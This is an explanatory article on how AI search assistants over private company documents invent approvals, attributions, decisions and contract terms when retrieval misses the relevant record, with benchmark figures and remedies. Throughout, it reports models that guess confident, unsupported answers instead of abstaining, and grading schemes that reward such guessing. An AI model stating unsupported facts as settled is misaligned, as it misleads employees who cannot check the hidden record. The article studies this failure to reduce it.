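# Invented facts about people and agreements in AI search over company documents

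## What document assistants do and what counts as an invented fact

A document assistant searches a company's private documents and has a language model write an answer from the results. Employees ask it questions in ordinary language, such as when the lease ends, what a customer complained about, or who signed off on a budget. Microsoft sells one as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and OpenAI offers another inside ChatGPT. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the material Copilot uses.

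Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) counts it among the most successful professional uses of language models, because it reduces fabrication and lets readers check an answer against its source documents. But if the model doesn't receive the relevant document, it may still say that someone approved something they didn't, or state a term that nobody agreed to. Researchers usually call such errors "hallucinations", a word with several meanings that the discount example below helps to distinguish.

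The documents are part of the difficulty. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulates a technology company with about 500,000 documents, in proportions meant to match a real one. Roughly four in five are chat messages or emails, and only 5,000 are pages of the curated company wiki. Real company archives rarely reach researchers because they are private and often legally sensitive (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026, *WinSyn*), so this benchmark and most measurements in the field use invented companies. *ENTLORE* (2026), a test set built from real, anonymised company documents, describes them as by-products of daily work. Their writers were not trying to answer questions a colleague would ask a year later.

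### An invented example

A salesperson asks the company's document assistant who approved a 12% discount for a customer. The finance director approved it in a chat thread by replying "fine by me, until June". The search misses this reply, which doesn't name a customer, and instead returns a request for the discount, a draft contract and an organisation chart. The assistant answers that the sales vice-president approved the discount on 3 March.

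The vice-president did not approve anything, and none of the three documents records an approval by anyone. The company, people and discount are fictional, but each step of the failure matches a step in how these systems work.

### From question to answer

The system first prepares the documents by splitting them into passages (often called chunks), which it will index, retrieve and show to the model. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the usual size of a passage at a few hundred tokens at most (a token is a word or part of one). Splitting can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic gives the example "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which identifies neither the company nor the quarter. The finance director's reply has a worse version of this problem.

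The system then indexes the passages, usually in two ways. The first is a keyword index, which records which words occur in which passages. The standard scoring formula, BM25, raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also adjusts for length, so that long passages don't score higher just because they contain more words.

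The other index uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of closeness between a question vector q and a passage vector p is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. An embedding search can therefore find passages that share no words with the question. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search can also pick up "elated" or "amazed". Embeddings are weaker on exact strings. In Anthropic's example, a search for "Error code TS-999" may return general material on error codes and miss the one page with that code, which a keyword index would find.

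The system searches both indexes for passages that match the question and merges the two ranked lists. Many systems add a reranker, another model that scores each passage against the question. In Anthropic's tests, the first search returned 150 passages and the reranker kept 20. The system puts the top passages and the question into the prompt, which is the text that the language model receives. The model uses the prompt to write its answer, often with links to the documents.

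In this basic form, as Weber notes, the language model plays no part in the search. It receives perhaps twenty passages out of millions and no information about the passages the search left out. For the discount question, the request and the draft contract score well on both indexes because they are about the discount. The reply shares no useful word with the question, and on its own it means little more than "yes, for a while".

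Newer assistants give the model more control over retrieval. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which the model itself runs searches, looks for words inside a document and opens the full text, for up to 15 rounds by default. Such a model could read the discount request, detect that a reply is missing and search for the thread, but it might not start that search. If it reaches the limit without an answer, the system forces it to respond from what it has gathered.

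### Four situations behind one question

Whether the assistant should name anyone depends on where the record is and whether the model can see it.

| Situation | In the discount example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The search retrieves the passage | The reply reaches the model with enough of the thread to identify the customer | The finance director approved it, until June |
| The passage exists, but the search misses it | The reply is in the index but not among the top results | No record of an approval found |
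| The passage exists, but the user may not see it | The thread belongs to a private finance channel | No record found among the documents open to this user |
| No record exists | The finance director agreed by telephone, or nobody agreed at all | No record of an approval found |

The first row requires more than giving the model the right words. "Fine by me, until June" does not answer the question unless the model also has the message being answered. Researchers call the context sufficient when the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question.

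The second row is a retrieval miss: the answer is in the company's records, but the search does not return the passage that contains it. The assistant should then abstain, which means saying that it cannot answer from the documents it has. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a model does in practice after a miss: it gives an incomplete answer, fabricates something to fill the gap, or abstains. The paper classes the abstention as unnecessary. That is fair to the system as a whole, since the records contained the answer, but the model received three documents that did not, so abstaining is its only honest option.

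The case in the third row is a deliberate result of permissions. Microsoft limits Copilot to work content that the user already has authority to open, and OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes the same rule. Without it, an assistant would reveal salaries and legal advice to anyone who asked. But the rule also means that two employees can ask the same question on the same day and get answers based on different evidence. Microsoft also warns that when Copilot finds no relevant, accessible source it "may give a more general answer". That may be harmless for a question about how discounts work, but a general answer can't tell an employee who approved a particular discount.

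In the last row, the absent record, no document in the searchable collection contains the answer. Sutradhar and colleagues stress that much of a company's knowledge is in people's heads and in conversations that nobody recorded. A record can also exist but be missing from the index. Microsoft's list of what its semantic index (the embedding side of Copilot's search) covers leaves out shared and archived mailboxes, so a search that relied on that index alone would not find an approval sent to a shared sales inbox.

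In all three of the lower rows, the model may have exactly the same passages, and it can't tell from them which row applies. The wording of the abstention therefore matters. "I found no record of an approval" is correct in all three cases, but "nobody approved it" is false in the second and third. Leung and colleagues give an example of this error. Asked how much a company called Green Fields raised in large-scale financing in December 2018, their system replied that the company had raised nothing that month. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, so it did not support that answer.

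### False, unsupported, or both

The claim about the vice-president is false, and the retrieved documents also do not support it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes these two faults. A test of faithfulness flags an answer if the reference text lacks sufficient evidence for at least one of its claims. A test of factual correctness flags an answer only if the reference text contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue.

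In their experiments, R is a short reference answer to a quiz question. For a document assistant, R is the set of retrieved passages. The request, the draft and the organisation chart neither support nor contradict the claim that the vice-president approved the discount. Someone with only those three documents can establish that the claim is unsupported, but to establish that it is false, they would need to read the chat thread or ask the vice-president.

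Unsupported answers are often true, at least on public facts. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three commercial systems 18 general-knowledge questions, three times each, after confirming that the document collection did not contain the answers. Any answer to such a "canary question" is therefore unsupported. The systems answered 74 times instead of declining, and 45 of those answers were correct. The correct answers most likely came from the models' training, and an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them as successes. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the systems tested.

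Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers working on summarisation counted anything absent from the source as a hallucination, even if it was true, while later researchers working on general question answering judged claims by whether they were true in the world. Under the paper's own definition, a hallucination must be false relative to a stated reference, and a claim can also be judged "unknown". The claim about the vice-president is unknown when checked against the three retrieved documents, but false when checked against what happened.

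The stricter, source-based standard suits a document assistant better. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave human raters a procedure for testing the same thing, whether an identified source supports a statement. Valjakka and colleagues show that this standard penalises correct extra detail in quiz answers, but they exempt retrieval systems from the criticism because faithfulness to the evidence is often the aim there. An auditor cannot use an approval that the assistant named correctly by luck. An unsupported claim is therefore a statement in an answer that the retrieved passages do not support, whether or not it is true.

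An answer can also be false even though a company document supports it. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another test built on simulated companies, includes figures that staff correct in chat and email while an older page keeps the original number. An assistant that repeats the old number has failed, but it has not invented anything.

### Four kinds of false fact

A false attribution credits a statement, action or document to a person who is not its source. Lee and colleagues test attribution with questions that ask for the source, requester, author or communicator of a piece of information, such as who sent a new colleague's welcome email. Many of the answers appear in a sender field or a byline.

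A false approval is an answer saying that someone authorised or agreed to something when no record shows it. Approvals are harder to get right because the assistant has to find an act of consent, match it to the right request and include any limit attached to it. The consent may be only a few words long. Sutradhar and colleagues observe that a "sounds good" sent to everyone on a thread conveys a commitment and closes the matter, though it has almost no literal content.

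A false decision is an assistant's claim that the company settled something when it did not, or settled it differently. The same researchers say that one decision can begin as a problem in an email, pass through a meeting and a written recommendation, and end in the minutes and a set of work tickets. An assistant that retrieves only the recommendation can easily report it as the outcome. A false contract term is a price, deadline or condition that the parties never agreed to. It may come from a draft that somebody later changed.

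One sentence can combine several of these. The answer about the vice-president is both a false approval and a false attribution, because it credits someone else with what the finance director did. It also adds a date on which nobody approved anything and leaves out "until June", so a salesperson who relies on it may promise the customer a discount with no end date.

### Why private facts are different

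When a search finds nothing useful, a model can often still answer questions about public facts from its training. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters with emails that US regulators released after investigating the energy company Enron, one of the few real corporate archives open to researchers. Without any documents, a model scored under 5% on questions about the emails, whereas scores above 60% are possible on popular public test sets. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the model did better with no documents than with a search that ranked the right document first less than 85% of the time.

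The Enron figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because Ryan and colleagues removed questions that either of two models could answer without the email, then tested one of those two. The models are also old. But newer training would not help with the discount. The finance director's reply has never left the company, so a model that lacks the passage cannot have learned it in training. It can still produce a plausible name from what it has learned about who tends to approve discounts.

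Readers are also poorly placed to catch the error. Anyone can look up a capital city, but the salesperson asked because they did not know who had approved the discount, and they may not have access to the thread that would show the answer is wrong. Microsoft and OpenAI both tell users to check an answer's sources. Here the links would open three genuine documents, two of them about the right discount, and the salesperson would have to notice that none of them contains an approval. The finance director would spot the mistake immediately but has no reason to see the answer.

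## Why the search misses the passage that records a decision

People record decisions briefly, and rarely in the words a colleague will later use to ask about them. That explains many retrieval misses, but the system can also lose a passage at other stages before it reaches the model. Leung and colleagues traced 832 wrong answers from a test system to the stage where each first went wrong. Splitting the documents caused 239 of them, the search 262 and the reranker 59, so about two-thirds of the errors began before the language model started its answer. These shares are rough, because an automatic classifier assigned the stages and agreed with human annotators only 58% of the time.

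### How a passage gets lost

Some passages lose their meaning when the system splits a document. For example, if a manager writes "Approved, go ahead" under a long request, the system may put the request in one passage and the reply in the next. A search for the subject of the request is then unlikely to find the reply. Leung and colleagues saw the same problem with public facts. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, their system missed the passage with the reason because the Philippines appeared there only as "the country". Broken links of this kind caused 207 of the 239 splitting errors.

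A search can miss a passage because colleagues refer to the same person in different ways. Maria Kowalska might be "@mkow" in chat, "Maria" in a meeting transcript and "the CFO" in the minutes. A keyword search for her full name can match only the transcript, and only on a first name that other employees may share. Embedding search can also miss subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) took subjects from Wikipedia and tested whether a search based on a related subject would find each one among 800 candidates. Contriever, a standard embedding model, put the right subject in its top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random selection. Newer models did better, but every model tested persistently missed some subjects. Unlike most employees, all of these subjects have a Wikipedia page.

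Codenames make a decision even harder to find. Suppose a team calls the new customer portal "Heron", and the minutes record "Heron is go for May". A question about the customer portal shares no useful word with that line, and an embedding model trained on public text will associate "heron" with birds. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which meeting notes record a launch decision under the project's internal codename. If the employee knows the codename, keyword search usually works. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a company system that promotes keyword results when the embedding search returns weak matches, which lets it handle questions containing internal acronyms.

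A passage that matches the question well can also be pushed out of the top results by near-identical versions of another document. When Ryan and colleagues cleaned the Enron emails, they removed 289,303 of 517,401 messages as duplicates or near-duplicates, including daily reports in which little but the figures changed. They then removed another 35,339 that appeared in full inside other emails. If a contract went through twelve drafts, those drafts can fill all ten top places, leaving the short email that accepted the final price in thirteenth.

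A passage that ranks just below the cut-off never reaches the model. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found the passages giving both sentences, but the reranker placed the one with the eight-year sentence below the cut-off. The model received only the other passage and answered that the defendant with four years had the longer sentence. Passing more passages to the model would have fixed this case, but it also adds irrelevant text, and Taghavi and colleagues warn that very long contexts can lower the quality of answers.

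Permission filters remove passages the user is not allowed to open, however well they match the query. If the approval for a new hire sits in a closed personnel channel, the hiring manager's search may return only the job advert and the interview schedule. Filtering after ranking can make this worse, because documents the manager is not allowed to open take up some of the top places.

No ranking method can find a decision that nobody recorded. For example, a supplier might agree to a later delivery date by telephone, and the buyer's next email might begin "As discussed". The search may well find that email, but it only refers to the conversation and doesn't include the date. Decisions made in chat can also be missing if the company never connected its chat application to the index.

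Finally, the evidence may sit in several records. Jeong and colleagues explain that an assistant checking whether a project is ready to launch may need the status from a project tracker, an approval from an email, the requirements from operational documents and the final decision from meeting notes. A search can find one of these and miss the rest. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies in a single question, the top passages were all about one of them.

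### How misses compound

Recall measures how much of the needed evidence a search returns. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, write it as

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

where G is the set of documents that the question needs and S is the set that the search returned. If an answer depends on four documents and three of them are among the first ten results, recall in the top ten is 0.75. Researchers then average this over all the test questions. The measure treats every needed document alike, so a recall of 0.75 could mean that the missing document is the approval itself.

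In the largest test on simulated company documents, described below, keyword search had an average recall of 68.4%. If a search had a 68.4% chance of finding each needed document, and finding one didn't change the chance of finding another, it would find both of two needed documents about 47% of the time (0.684² = 0.468) and all three of three about 32% of the time (0.684³ = 0.320).

The independence assumption is rough because some questions are easier than others. If the probability were 0.9 for half the questions and 0.468 for the other half, the average would still be 0.684, but the search would find both documents 51% of the time. Other effects lower the chance of finding both. The needed documents compete for the same ten places, and the second may use words that appear in the first but not in the question. Without any assumption about how the two finds are related, the chance of finding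 both could be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The 68.4% figure is also for finding documents, and a system that finds the right document may still pass the wrong part of it to the model.

Wu, Liang and Li (2026), in *SAG2*, report the share of questions for which every supporting passage is among the first ten results, which they call "AllEvidence". They tested their search tool on a public set of questions that each need several passages. When they let a language model call the tool up to three times, average recall rose by 8.8 percentage points and AllEvidence rose by 19.6. A modest gain in recall can therefore let the search find all the evidence for many more questions.

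### Recall in a simulated company

The 68.4% comes from EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026. It has 500 questions about the roughly 500,000 documents of its invented company, and 470 of the questions come with a list of the documents needed to answer them. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of searching. The keyword search used BM25 and the embedding search used a large OpenAI model, and each returned ten documents. The third used an agent, a language model that had up to ten minutes per question to browse the folders and run shell commands such as "grep" (which finds lines containing a given text).

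| Type of question | Number | Keyword search | Embedding search | Agent with shell tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions with listed documents | 470 | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Basic: one document, some shared words | 175 | 77.7% | 48.6% | 61.7% |
| Reworded: one document, few shared words | 125 | 43.2% | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Several documents from one project | 40 | 65.5% | 49.2% | 43.2% |
| Every relevant document needed | 20 | 46.5% | 33.4% | 59.0% |

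All three methods did much worse on the reworded questions. Embedding search came last, finding only a quarter of the needed documents, even though handling rewording was supposed to be its strength. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because embedding models have seen few codenames, tickets or office chats in training, but they leave the question open. The agent did best where it had to find every relevant document, possibly because it could look through nearby files once it had found one.

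Sun and colleagues also tested samples from 5,000 documents up to the full set, and both keyword and embedding search found a smaller share of the needed documents as the collection grew. Each added document could be mistaken for a needed one. Company documents are already similar to one another because many cover the same customers and projects. In the simulated company, the average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83, the same as in a sample of real documents from the researchers' own firm. In a collection of web pages, it was 0.69.

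That firm is Onyx, which makes company search software and employs most of the authors. Sun and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks Onyx's product first with 72.4 points out of 100, while the lowest listed system has 24.9. The conflict of interest matters more for that ranking than for the recall figures above, because those figures describe standard methods rather than Onyx's product, and anyone can download the documents and questions to repeat the test.

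The benchmark has no category for questions about people, which is a more serious gap for questions about approvals. Sun and colleagues leave "people-centric questions", about who is responsible for what and who works with whom, to future work. They explain that documents refer to people inconsistently, by full name, handle or title, and that a person is rarely the main subject of any one document. Both problems affect the question "Who approved this?", so recall on such questions may well be lower than 68.4%.

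The benchmark's questions also rely disproportionately on wiki pages and support tickets, while approvals tend to be in chat and email. Wiki pages and support tickets make up about 2% of the documents, but wiki pages supply evidence for 24% of the questions with listed documents and support tickets for 21%. The simulated chat threads are also longer and more focused than real ones, many of which consist of a single message, so a message that says only "fine by me" is probably rarer in the benchmark than in an office.

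Ryan and colleagues found that keyword search put the right Enron email in its top five for 87.5% of questions, against 54.1% for ColBERT, an embedding method that keeps a separate vector for every token. But their pipeline rewrote each question until it singled out one email among ten similar ones, so the questions name particular people and events. An employee who wants to know who approved something can't put that person's name in the search, so keyword search may do worse on that question.

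### Theoretical limits of embedding search

The poor results for embeddings raise the question of whether better models could fix them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a vector with a fixed number of dimensions cannot serve every possible question. Suppose a collection has n documents, and that for every set of k documents there should be some question vector that scores those k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. Question vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart. That means a small ball of radius γ around each of them touches no other, and a space with d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls. The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), can't exceed the number of balls, so

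d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires embeddings with at least 12 dimensions to return any pair of documents, 425 to return any set of 100, and 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Weller and colleagues found that embeddings needed several times these minimums in practice, even when they fitted them directly to the test. Still, this limit matters more when someone requests every contract with a certain clause than when they ask about one approval and the message it answers.

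In their practical test, embedding models did worse than the theorem requires. The test has 50,000 short documents listing things that people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100, while keyword search was nearly perfect. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in a 46-document version, keyword search's score fell by almost 90%, to below that of most embedding models. A company's archive contains both the kind of difficulty that hurt the embedding models and the kind that hurt keyword search.

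Later work places the bottleneck in the question vectors that models produce. Wikum and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed and calculated the best possible vector for each question. These vectors would have given a recall of 95% or more on nearly all of 20 public datasets, including the one about likes. The models' own question vectors rarely reached 50%, under a strict count of only as many results as there are correct documents. Further training mostly improved results on the training questions. On one set of difficult questions, a large model reached 98% recall on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) also found that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

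A short approval message may be retrievable with the right query vector, but the model turns the employee's question into one that isn't close enough to the message's vector. Longer vectors are unlikely to solve this. The remedies with measured gains change what goes into the index or add another way to find the passage.

### Remedies within the search

The easiest first step is to split documents better. Leung and colleagues split them at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and passed more passages to the model. Correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. By their classifier's count, splitting errors fell from 239 to 88 and search errors from 262 to 130.

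Added context can help the search find a message that never named its subject, which careful splitting can't do. In Anthropic's method, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short note on what each passage is about, and the system indexes the note together with the passage. For the reply in the discount thread, the note could name the customer and the discount. In Anthropic's tests, 5.7% of needed passages were missing from the top 20 results without the notes, and 3.7% with them. The tests used code, fiction and research papers, so the effect on office chat may differ. A note can also be wrong, and one that ties a reply to the wrong request would make a false approval easier to find.

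Taghavi and colleagues apply a related idea to subjects that searches tend to miss. Their system predicts which subjects these are from their vectors, then indexes an extra version of each document with background text from Wikipedia added. This raised the average ranking score by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. A company would need its own source of background, perhaps a staff directory that lists each person's handle and job title.

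Most search engines can also combine keyword and embedding search, including Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Weaviate and Microsoft's Azure AI Search, according to *PILLAR* (2026), though many simple assistants still use embeddings alone. When Anthropic added keyword search to its notes, the share of missing passages fell again, from 3.7% to 2.9%. Saragadam and Pujari (2026), in *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion*, tested their own combination of keyword search, embeddings and a graph of linked items on internal documents at the telecoms company Vodafone Idea. It reached 79% recall in the top ten results, 16 points above embeddings alone. Such documents are full of technical terms and vendors' acronyms, which suit keyword search.

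Combining the two methods doesn't always help, and the usual way of merging their results may be one reason. Reciprocal rank fusion gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points for rank r on each list and adds the points together. A passage that comes first on one list and is absent from the other gets 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that comes fiftieth on both gets 2/110, or 0.0182, so it ranks higher. Merging can therefore push down a message that only one method found, such as a decision recorded under a codename. OGX, an open-source project, compared combined search with embeddings alone on four public datasets. Recall in the top ten improved on two, barely changed on one and fell on the other.

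Software settings also affect search results. *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a study of when combined search does harm, tested different implementations of BM25 on the same collection of COVID-19 research. One scored 0.656 and another 0.459 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. A company that finds one search method better than another may partly be comparing software defaults.

Another approach is to reword the question. Microsoft's search service can send up to ten rewritten versions of a question to the index, and Microsoft reports that rewriting and a new reranker together improved ranking quality by 22 points. Rewriting alone did little for searches of the Enron emails. Ryan and colleagues found that keyword recall was 87.5% without rewriting and between 82.5% and 88.5% with it, depending on the model. Those questions already contained the right names, so rewriting had little to improve.

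Wu and colleagues take new search terms from the documents instead. Their system starts with the top 100 keyword results, and a model scores each one on whether it supplies a fact that the answer needs. The system then searches for distinctive terms from the best passages, for up to two more rounds. If an early result mentions that the customer portal is called Heron, the next round can search for "Heron". The system reached 81.1% recall in the top ten results on the full EnterpriseRAG-Bench. Its advantage over plain keyword search, measured in the top five results, rose from 7.3 to 14.8 points as the collection grew from about 1,100 documents to 512,000. All three researchers work at Zleap AI and were testing their own system.

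### Maps of people and projects

Jeong and colleagues work out the connections between documents before anyone asks a question. Their system, CorpusMap, first uses a language model to list the kinds of things that matter in a collection, such as people, projects and incidents. It then finds each mention of these things and classifies it as something already on the map, something new, or too unclear to link. Everything that appears in at least two documents gets a page with its different names, some key facts and links to every document that mentions it. An agent can then go from a discount request to the customer's page, and from there to a thread that the original question would not have matched.

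On the 80 EnterpriseRAG-Bench questions that need several documents, giving a GPT-5.5 agent CorpusMap in addition to the plain files raised document recall from 61.6% to 76.2% and correct answers from 62% to 74%. Across three benchmarks and four models, the map improved overall quality by 6.4 to 11.7 points. Agents also read 34% to 57% less text on average because they spent less effort rediscovering how documents were related.

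The main tests used only 2,819 documents from the benchmark, although the map kept its advantage as Jeong and colleagues added more. Cost is a bigger obstacle to using the map on a whole archive. Building it with GPT-5.5 cost up to $4,732, and at the same price per document, the full benchmark would cost about $860,000. A cheaper model built a map for at most $75, or about $14,000 for the full benchmark, and that map still helped every model tested. A version that used small, freely available tools instead of a language model to find and link the names worked about as well.

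A map also complicates permissions, because a page about a person gathers facts from many documents, some of which a reader may not be allowed to open. Jeong and colleagues therefore recommend building and serving the map according to access rights, for example with a separate map for each permission level. Colleagues in finance would then see a link to the private approval thread on the finance director's page, but the salesperson's map would have to leave the thread out.

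## Why the model answers when the record is missing

When retrieval misses the record, the model can still decline to answer. In the discount example, it may instead name the sales vice-president, partly because common training and testing methods reward guessing. The passages and the question can also encourage a guess, because the passages are about the right discount and the question is worded as if someone approved it.

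### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but people's birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

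They prove that producing true statements is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Suppose a test contains equal shares of true and false statements, and a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model produces a false statement, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of test statements that it misclassifies as valid or invalid, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and is usually small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones will therefore produce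 many wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem doesn't give an error rate for company questions because it covers the kinds of facts found in the training text, which didn't include the finance director's approval.

In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce such errors. They judge the results partly by test scores. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used this scoring, and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining.

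Suppose a model gives the vice-president a 50% chance of being the approver, the finance director 30% and everyone else combined 20%. Naming the vice-president scores half a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that the same holds for a system with search whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

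A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If p is the probability that the answer is right and a wrong answer costs k points, the average score from answering is

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. It rises to 50% for a penalty of k = 1, 75% for k = 3, 80% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 9. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. With k = 4, naming the vice-president at 50% confidence loses 1.5 points on average.

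Do Rosario and colleagues used k = 4 to score their three commercial systems. Google's system had the highest plain accuracy at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI's at 94.8%. But Google's system answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, in which the collection did not contain the answer, while OpenAI's answered 12. The penalty score counted every canary answer as wrong and ranked OpenAI's system first, although its lead over Google's narrowly missed statistical significance.

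Grading also affects which remedies look worthwhile. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, tested a remedy on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would show the seven-point loss but not the drop in wrong answers.

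GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The threshold rule only helps if the model's confidence is accurate, and these models were overconfident.

Outsiders can't test the argument directly, because they can't retrain a commercial model under different grading, but a smaller experiment shows how easily training can remove abstention. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained two small open models on 2,000 questions with their correct answers. One of them, Mistral 3 7B, had abstained on 11.8% of questions in a set that requires combining several facts. After training, it never abstained, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%. When the researchers replaced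 a random fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", the model still abstained on only 1.2% of questions.

### What counts as enough evidence

Joren and colleagues also defined sufficient context, and many later studies use their definition. Retrieved text is sufficient context for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a person for a "who" question. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can run it before the model replies.

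The text may require the reader to combine up to four facts, but it has to supply the connections between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. In the discount example, the organisation chart shows who runs sales and the request shows that sales wanted a discount. Nothing connects the vice-president to an approval, so the context is insufficient even though every document is relevant. However, an email that credits the approval to the wrong person would count as sufficient.

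To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues asked a language model to label each pair of question and context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult pairs, which leaves about eight mistakes. The pairs used public questions and included no office chat.

They then used these labels to sort the answers of four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 27B. Even with sufficient context, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With insufficient context, they abstained more but still gave many wrong answers. The leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time on insufficient context. The researchers believe this is mostly because the models already knew the answers from training, though some questions also had only two possible answers and were easier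 to guess. With insufficient context, Claude abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini and got fewer questions right.

### How retrieved passages affect abstention

Adding retrieved text made the 2024 models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without it and on 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence.

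Fewer abstentions can be a good sign, since retrieval is meant to turn "I don't know" into a correct answer. The researchers' figures for two small models show both effects. Each cell gives the result without retrieved text, then with it.

| Model and test set | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 2.8% → 19.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% | 76.4% → 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotPotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 24.2% → 22.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% |
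| Mistral 3 7B, MuSiQue | 6.6% → 28.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% | 29.8% → 11.8% |
| Mistral 3 7B, HotPotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 60.4% → 44.2% | 7.6% → 9.2% |

Wrong answers rose in only one of the four rows. But these averages mix cases with sufficient and insufficient context, and the danger is in the insufficient ones. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. The retrieved passages may not explain the whole increase, because questions for which a search finds too little may also be harder.

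A later experiment separates the effect of the passages from the difficulty of the questions. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" as one option. Each question came with a page about the drug. Some pages named the disease in the answer, some named only the broader family of diseases it belongs to, and some mentioned neither.

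A page that mentioned neither raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page. A page that named only the family raised it by about half as much, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. So text that holds part of the answer can encourage a guess, though irrelevant text doesn't always do so.

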